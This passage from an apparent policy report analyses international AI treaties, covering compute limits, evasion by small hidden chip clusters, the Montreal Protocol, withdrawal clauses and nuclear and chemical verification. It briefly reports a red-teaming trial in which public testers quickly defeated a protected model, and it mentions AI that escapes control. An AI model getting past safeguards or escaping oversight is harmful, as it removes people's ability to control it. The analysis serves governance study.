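| 160 chips at 40% | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 2 days | 6 months |
| 1,000 chips at 40% | 3.5 × 10²² | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues use the third set of assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic. Under these assumptions, breaking the ban would take two years instead of five, and someone with a legal, unmonitored set of chips could enter the monitored band within about a week without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

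Ten owners with 16 chips each could break the ban in six months if they linked their machines. The draft would forbid this because it counts linked chips as one group, but each site would look lawful from outside. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need only a month. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could still find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody was actively hiding them, but that smaller sites would be much harder to find. The ban would therefore depend heavily on finding existing chips at the start and tracking new ones.

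### Whether a fixed threshold becomes obsolete

The main objection to compute limits is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If so, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2026 produces roughly what a run of 3 × 10²⁴, the scale of DeepSeek-V3, did when they published the draft a year earlier. After another 4.2 years, a run of 10²² FLOP would match one of 10²⁴ today, and 16 unmonitored chips could complete it in 18 days. This hundredfold reduction would take 6.6 years if the compute needed fell twofold each year, and less than three if it fell fivefold.

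Small training runs may not benefit that much from algorithmic progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. In that case, 16 chips would become dangerous later than the simple calculation suggests. But progress can also come in jumps. On the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

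Developers have also shifted effort to the stages after the first, largest training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5, partly because it relied more on later training. A treaty that counted only the initial run would not cover that later training. The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP that would cover a large programme of it. The draft would not cover gains from letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, because it sets no limit on compute for running models at monitored sites.

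Supporters of compute limits reply that the parties can revise them. Miotti and Wasil proposed a yearly review in Geneva, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have suggested reviews as often as every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A government that believed it was ahead could therefore block the revision.

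Lowering the threshold has practical limits too. As it falls, smaller sites can violate it, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail. A lower threshold also doesn't address models that already exist, especially open-weight ones. If it fell far enough, it would cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these, and they oppose doing so.

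This is why they want to restrict research as well. If the restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed would take more than 11 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of 4.2. But a small team can work on algorithms with few chips and few outward signs, so compliance with the research restrictions would be much harder to monitor than compliance with the compute limit. Without those restrictions, a fixed compute limit would probably give governments a few years to agree on something better.

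### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a compute threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. Development above the threshold would not be banned, but an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause it if the network found the risks unacceptable. They present the proposal as combining measures that governments could adopt immediately with a structure that can change with research. They want it to be international because AI's harms cross borders and because competition could otherwise lead states to neglect safety.

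Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The MIRI draft would forbid it unless an exception applied, while the conditional treaty would let the company continue as long as the auditors found the risks acceptable. The conditional treaty therefore keeps more of AI's benefits and stops fewer harmless projects. It also makes the threshold less critical, because if the threshold is set too low, a developer has to go through an audit rather than give up the whole project.

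But it relies on evaluations that cannot yet establish that a model is safe. Scher and colleagues object that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would then also have to control every use of it. Their objection is strong if dangerous abilities can appear suddenly between audits, and weaker if abilities grow gradually enough for auditors to detect them early. Auditors could reduce the risk by requiring protection against theft before training starts and by testing versions of the model during training.

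The two proposals are more alike in their early steps than in their final ones. The second stage of MIRI's gradual start has the United States and China notify each other of training runs above an agreed threshold, and a conditional treaty would need similar notices so that auditors know which models to examine. The two governments could adopt that duty without agreeing on how likely extinction is. They would also learn from the notices whether they count training compute in the same way, before either has to stop a run because of that count.

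## Getting states to join, stay in and update the rules

A government can benefit from an AI treaty without joining it. If other countries pay for audits and delay risky training runs, people everywhere are a little safer, including those whose own governments do neither. Economists use the term "free rider" for a state that benefits in this way without contributing. A state that has joined may still be tempted to free ride, because it can leave or refuse new rules as the technology changes.

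### Barrett's model of a self-enforcing treaty

The economist Scott Barrett worked out how much free riding limits what a treaty can achieve. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, models treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so each state takes part only if that suits it. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, sets out a simple version with N identical countries that share a pollution problem. If country i cuts its pollution by qᵢ, and all countries together cut theirs by Q, its net benefit is

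wQ − cqᵢ²/2

Here w is what each country gains from one unit of reduction anywhere, and c sets how steeply the cost of cutting rises. A country acting alone cuts q = w/c units, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than w. If all N countries acted for their common good, each would cut N times as much.

A treaty's members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each of the k members cuts kw/c, while each outsider still cuts w/c. The treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. FAO's example has ten countries, with w = 10 and c = 0.25.

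| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit of each member | Net benefit of each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have joined, a third gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the model assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. The stable treaty therefore has three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain. Members cut more when a country joins and less when one leaves. But cutting less also hurts the remaining members, so they cannot credibly threaten to cut much less.

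Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable membership can range from no countries to all of them. But when many countries share the problem, a large membership is stable only if cooperation adds little to what states would have done anyway. Barrett's second model, in which countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, gives equally discouraging results for large groups.

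The result depends on assuming that the countries are identical, that the treaty doesn't affect their trade, and that the others notice at once when a member stops cutting. With only two countries, both join. On FAO's values for w and c, each gets 800 with a treaty and 600 without one, and neither gains by leaving because the other would then stop cutting too. But if one could cheat secretly, it would get 1,000 and its partner 400. So a treaty between the United States and China has better prospects in this model than one among 190 states, provided each of the two can quickly see what the other is doing.

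Trade can also change the result. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that sanctions on non-parties can make joining a coordination game, in which each state prefers to join once enough others have. In FAO's example, a trade loss of 600 would bring in the fourth country, but keeping the tenth from leaving would take a loss of 12,600. The penalty therefore has to grow with the membership. Under a ban on trade with outsiders, it grows automatically, because each new member leaves the outsiders with fewer trading partners.

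### What the Montreal Protocol did

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is the best example of such a ban. It controls chemicals that thin the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and sprays. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and, in its current form, to stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. In 1991 the parties also listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, that they would no longer buy from non-parties. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021) describes how the market left to non-parties shrank as more countries joined.

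A non-party could escape the ban if the parties found that it was following the rules and reporting its data, so the ban penalized conduct rather than failure to ratify. Article 4 also treats a party that has not accepted the controls on a newer substance as a non-party for that substance, which gives existing parties a reason to accept amendments.

Developing countries had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer and wanted affordable refrigerators, so the Montreal Protocol let those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person delay compliance by ten years. Industrialised countries had to end their own CFC consumption by 1996, apart from agreed essential uses, and developing countries by 2010. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of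 converting a refrigerator factory. If the money or technology falls short, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply. The other parties may not start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the problem.

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was agreed. Barrett argues that such payments shifted the free-rider problem instead of removing it, because the treaty now depended on rich countries continuing to pay. They have paid several billion dollars into the fund.

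Since 1990 the parties have also had to review the controls at least every four years, with advice from panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts. Many of the technical experts come from industry and know which substitutes are ready, so governments can judge when an earlier deadline would be affordable.

The parties can then tighten the limits by adjustment, which binds all of them without fresh ratification. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. If 110 developing countries and 40 others voted, a proposal backed by all 110 developing countries and 20 of the others would fail despite its 130 votes, because it would need 21 of the others. Originally, the two-thirds had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption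 of the controlled substances. The 1990 amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this test with the separate majorities, which reduced the largest consumers' power and gave developing countries a collective veto.

In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The original treaty would only have halved CFC consumption by 1998, but within five years the parties had agreed to end it in industrialised countries by 1996. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), changes adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996.

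Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and Finke notes that none has withdrawn. The UN reported in 2023 that the parties had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. According to a United Nations (2018) handbook, the ozone layer should recover around the middle of the century, although scientists expect recovery over Antarctica to take until about 2066. Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China, but emissions fell again within a few years.

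The treaty's design only partly explains its wide membership. American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country acted. Barrett's model would predict wide membership when states have such strong reasons to act alone. The trade ban and the fund mattered most for countries without those reasons.

### Would the same approach work for AI?

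The supply of advanced AI chips is at least as concentrated as CFC production was, so a similar trade rule is feasible. Members could sell chips and cloud computing only to countries that test their models and report incidents, whether or not those countries have joined. *Earth stewardship* describes a related climate proposal by the economist William Nordhaus, in which members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders could not get. Most governments would find such an offer hard to refuse because their companies depend on imported chips and models. A fund could make joining more attractive by paying for testing laboratories and computing power in poorer countries.

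Neither the United States nor China would feel the same pressure. The United States designs the leading chips, and China is building its own chip industry, partly in response to American export controls. A wider trade ban might put more pressure on them, but Barrett has warned that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members would have to show that they were willing to lose the trade themselves.

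Frontier AI also differs from CFCs in what could replace it. The companies that made CFCs could sell the replacement chemicals, and customers still got working refrigerators. If frontier AI were limited, people could still use older models and specialised systems, which may be enough for many hospitals and factories. But a developer whose value depends on building a more capable general model would have no comparable product to sell.

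The most serious difference between AI and CFCs is strategic. No government expected CFCs to help it win a war, but a lead in AI may be worth more when rivals hold back, so a successful treaty could increase the temptation to leave it. A single holdout may also do more harm with AI. Damage to the ozone layer depended on total emissions, so a small country outside the Montreal Protocol made little difference, whereas a single AI developer could release a model that escapes control.

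The Montreal approach is therefore promising for a treaty on testing and reporting, where states lose much less by complying than by losing access to chips and markets. It is much less promising for a treaty that halts frontier development, which would depend mainly on whether the United States and China each believe that the other has stopped.

### Ways to update the technical rules

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the limits on a listed substance through an adjustment, but they usually need an amendment to add a new substance. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not normally bind a party that does not accept it, so parties can end up with different duties. The ozone parties used both methods at a meeting in September 1997. The adjustments were due to take effect six months after the United Nations notified the parties, while the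 amendment needed ratifications and did not enter into force until November 1999.

Shipping treaties rely on tacit acceptance, under which a state consents to a change by not objecting in time. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever entered into force. Under its 1974 successor, a change to most technical rules takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Any government that objects in time is exempt from the change. The Montreal Protocol used a similar method for its list of products, which applied only to parties that "have not objected".

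The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its lists of chemicals, called schedules, in an annex that is easier to change than the treaty itself. If the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved for everyone. If a party objects, all the parties decide, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The parties first changed the schedules in November 2019, when they added Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in England the year before. The treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the new entries mainly extended the rules on declarations and inspections. An AI treaty could state its general duty in the main text and put compute figures and test methods in an annex.

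The table compares how long each method takes after governments have agreed on a change. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Method | Example | Time from adoption to effect | Who must follow it | Fall in compute needed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Ozone treaty, 1997 | 26 months | States that ratify | About elevenfold |
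| Tacit acceptance | Safety at sea convention | Usually at least 18 months | All that do not object | About fivefold |
| Adjustment by consensus or vote | Ozone treaty, 1995 | 8 months | All parties | About twofold |
| Revisable annex | Chemical schedules, 2019 | 6 months | All parties | Slightly under twofold |

Of these methods, only adjustments and revisable annexes are fast enough for a compute limit. But the United States and China are unlikely to let other states outvote them on their own models, and if each had a veto, either could block any tightening. The drafters could avoid this by writing the tightening into the treaty. For example, the limit could fall by two-thirds each year unless the parties agreed to stop it. A veto would then block a decision to stop the cuts, and the limit would keep falling. If AI progress slowed, the schedule would restrict harmless models, and a government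 that could not stop it might leave the treaty.

### Leaving a treaty

If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets a party leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the party must give 12 months' notice. Article 62 also allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke suggests that the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties in AI might count as such a change. That seems doubtful, since anyone negotiating an AI treaty would foresee it.

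Arms treaties usually include an explicit withdrawal clause. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain those events. The government therefore has to justify its decision in public, but nobody has the power to reject its reasons.

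North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the original notice period remained. Many governments do not accept that the withdrawal was valid, and the treaty's parties have never settled the matter. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws remains responsible for earlier breaches, but North Korea kept the reactor and plutonium it had acquired as a member.

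The five European states that gave notice in 2025 were the first to leave the landmine treaty, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). They deposited their notices between June and August, and each had to wait six months before leaving (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and Finland was due to follow on 10 January 2026, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 remaining parties, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined recently.

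The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a state leave while it is engaged in an armed conflict. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty during the war, but the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow this. According to Human Rights Watch, Ukraine has since made and used new mines in breach of the treaty. The rule against wartime withdrawal is meant to keep the ban in place when armies most want to break it, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave before one starts.

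### How much warning a notice period gives

A state remains bound during the notice period, and the others can use that time to negotiate or prepare. The length of the period matters less when the technology takes longer to develop. North Korea needed almost four years after its withdrawal to test a weapon, so the three months' notice was a small part of the warning other states had. A country leaving an AI treaty might already have the chips it needed, and the notice period would then be nearly all the warning the remaining parties got. The Colossus machine of March 2025, running at 40% of its peak speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

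A long notice period is also dangerous if a non-party is catching up, so Finke prefers four months. But he notes that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months. About a quarter of 86 agreements in an earlier study had a notice period shorter than four months. The treaty could set a normal period of 12 months and shorten it to four if its technical body confirmed that a non-party was building a prohibited site.

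Money could also discourage withdrawal. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that members pay into a common fund and receive refunds as they cut emissions. An AI treaty could require deposits that a state would lose by leaving, though a government that expected a decisive lead in AI might be willing to give up the money.

### Deciding when an AI limit should end

In a paper presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Finke examines how parties could end a limit once it has served its purpose. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute and some states with weaker AI remain outside the agreement. He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and one for ending the agreement a termination condition. He grades seven options on how accurately they track the risk, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty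 they leave to states, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
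| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements, and he gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty. Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores best on accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. He considers requiring a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful answers. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none defeated it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon. A treaty could instead wait for a period without incidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit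 could cause an incident.

Finke's five-year term would give a new organisation time to propose better conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. He would allow early withdrawal only because he assumes an outsider could catch up, and would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could.

The limit is most vulnerable when its term ends, because even the two-year extension needs the parties' agreement. A government that wanted to resume racing could reject every proposal and wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of parties might be enough to move to the next phase. This would stop a minor party from blocking the move, but it would not help if the United States or China held out. An automatic extension would remove the incentive to wait, but both governments might then refuse to sign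 a limit that either could prolong indefinitely.

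## Checking compliance: the nuclear, chemical and biological record

A government decides whether to extend a limit or let it lapse based on what it believes other governments have been doing. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep their obligations. States have tried to verify compliance with limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for more than half a century, with good results for some technologies and almost none for others.

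### From declaration to finding

Most verification systems follow a similar order.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A state lists its materials, weapons and sites | The state itself |
| Routine inspection | Inspectors compare the list with what they find | The inspection agency, within limits in the treaty |
| Independent detection | Satellites, sensors or defectors reveal something missing from the list | Whoever holds the evidence, usually a government |
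| Clarification | The suspected state has to explain | Another party or the agency asks |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice | A party requests it, and other parties may be able to stop it |
| Finding | A formal judgement that the state broke its obligations | Usually a vote of governments |

Technical staff do much of the early work, but governments control the later steps. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that doubts another's compliance can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation. If the doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the parties. It can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other party's territory. The suspected state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. The state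 can, however, keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, and may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

North Korea went through almost the whole sequence in 1992 and 1993. It declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspection agency, that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors took samples, and the chemistry pointed to several rounds of separation, contradicting the declaration. American satellite images then showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. The IAEA asked for an explanation and, in February 1993, for a special inspection, its nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection. North Korea refused, and the IAEA could not force entry. In March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors found it in non-compliance.

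### Accounting for nuclear material

The NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states on 30 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

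The basic method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, the operator records what was there at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what is there at the end:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 200 kg, ships 220 kg and ends with 477 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Imprecise scales and material stuck in pipes can cause such a gap without any theft. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, and they take their own measurements to test the operator's figures.

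The gap becomes alarming when it approaches a "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone might need to make a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it. Critics consider both figures too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Large plants pose a harder problem, because a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, within that error.

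Detection also has to come in time. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, these goals are based on the assumption that the state has already built and tested the factories it needs and made the other parts of the bomb, so the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed to convert the material. But the IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could be made into bomb components in seven to ten days, so a monthly check could come too late.

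Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. After measuring a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and a camera in a tamper-proof housing records the room. Neither stops a theft, but an intact seal means the earlier measurement is still valid. If a seal breaks or a camera fails for long enough, inspectors have to measure again.

### How many containers to open

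Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store has N containers, the state has emptied d of them, and an inspector opens n. Any one of the empty containers escapes the inspector's choice with probability 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the inspector accepts a probability b of missing them all, the number to open is

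n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/d))

Suppose a state holds 1,000 containers, each with 0.4 kg of plutonium. To remove a significant quantity (8 kg), it must empty at least 20 of them. With N = 1,000, d = 20 and b = 0.1, the sample size n is about 109, so an inspector who opens 109 randomly chosen containers has a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one.

| Containers emptied | To open for a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
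|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 950 | 990 |
| 5 | 369 | 451 | 602 |
| 20 | 109 | 139 | 206 |
| 100 | 23 | 30 | 45 |

Inspectors need to sample only a few items when a violation has to involve many, but sampling is almost useless when one item is enough. They must also choose items unpredictably, or the state will prepare the containers it expects them to open. A state could instead spread a diversion out by taking 8 grams from each of the 1,000 containers. Each container would then be short by only 2%, which a quick reading might miss. Inspectors therefore make rough measurements on many items and very precise ones on a few.

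The formula works because N, the number of containers on the state's own list, is known. An inspector who opened all 1,000 would still know nothing about a second, undeclared store in another town.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One method used huge electromagnets, a technique from the American bomb programme of the 1940s that few experts expected anyone to revive. An Iraqi defector had described the project. When inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying the equipment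 away in June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

The accounting had not failed. Iraq's agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, but on routine inspections, inspectors went only to agreed points at declared sites. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had no evidence to support the request.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to enter other buildings, usually on 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to clean away completely. The safeguards specialists Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as the end of one stage in the system's history.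 The IAEA later moved to a "State-level concept", under which it considers everything it knows about a country together instead of judging each facility alone.

The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA draw a stronger conclusion, but the process is slow. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in 2024. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it had found no diversion of declared material but was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared.

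### Iran since the air strikes

In Iran, inspectors had measured the enriched uranium and then lost track of it. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the IAEA's last estimate as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month.

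Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), published on an Iranian news site, summarizes the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 on what followed. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025. In September it agreed in Cairo on a procedure for inspections, but it ended the agreement on 20 November. Satellite images later showed vehicles coming and going at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to check the stock in February 2026, and Iran refused. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute the uranium under IAEA supervision, but President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

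On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". In September and October inspectors worked only at the Bushehr power station. In mid-November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

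Iran's safety argument is somewhat persuasive for a collapsed tunnel or a site that might be bombed again. It does not explain why Iran also withheld a written account of where the uranium is, which it could supply without letting anyone into a building. Iranian officials may fear that Israel and the United States would use such an account to choose what to bomb next. Inspection depends on states revealing where their most valuable assets are, and they have less reason to do so if the information might help an attacker.

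The IAEA has not found that Iran is building a bomb. In its November report, the agency said it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran of the one-month goal for verifying highly enriched uranium. By November 2026 about 17 months had passed without verification. Satellites could show the trucks at Isfahan but not their contents.

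### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that parties declared. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023, more than eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Inspectors also visit civilian factories, because some ingredients of nerve agents are also used in products such as pesticides.

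Lack of money, as well as lack of access, limits this work. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties in November 2026 that about 20 million euros of the year's contributions, a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. She asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

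No party has requested a challenge inspection. A government that does so may reveal how it learned about a site, and if inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim innocence. The accused state may also retaliate with its own request. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one despite these risks in April 2018. They bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma, and the article calls the choice of one target questionable. An inspection might have shown what was at that site, although Syria would have had several days to remove the evidence.

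Syria joined the treaty in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. OPCW staff soon found inconsistencies in the declaration. Syria listed 26 locations, and the OPCW came to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

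The OPCW's then director-general told governments that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" under the treaty (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The parties had to vote in 2018 to let a team identify who was behind the attacks in Syria. In 2020 the team held Syrian government forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the Secretariat had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration. When Syria did not, the parties suspended some of its rights in April 2021, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

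Inspectors rightly distrusted Syria's chemical weapons declaration for more than a decade, but they made real progress in finding what it left out only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The new government added a production plant and two storage sites to the declaration in June, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The parties restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs in August, but Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026) reports that 19 of 26 questions about the original declaration remain open.

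A similar argument about who may investigate is now under way over Ukraine. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government accuses Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield, which the treaty forbids. It cites a Ukrainian national report and asks the parties to support the OPCW in independently identifying those responsible.

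### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, notes that the convention has no independent inspection body. Parties are supposed to exchange annual reports, but many send none. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The UN Secretary-General can also investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, through a mechanism that International Peace Institute (2017) distinguishes from the OPCW's own. This mechanism does not provide routine checks on laboratories.

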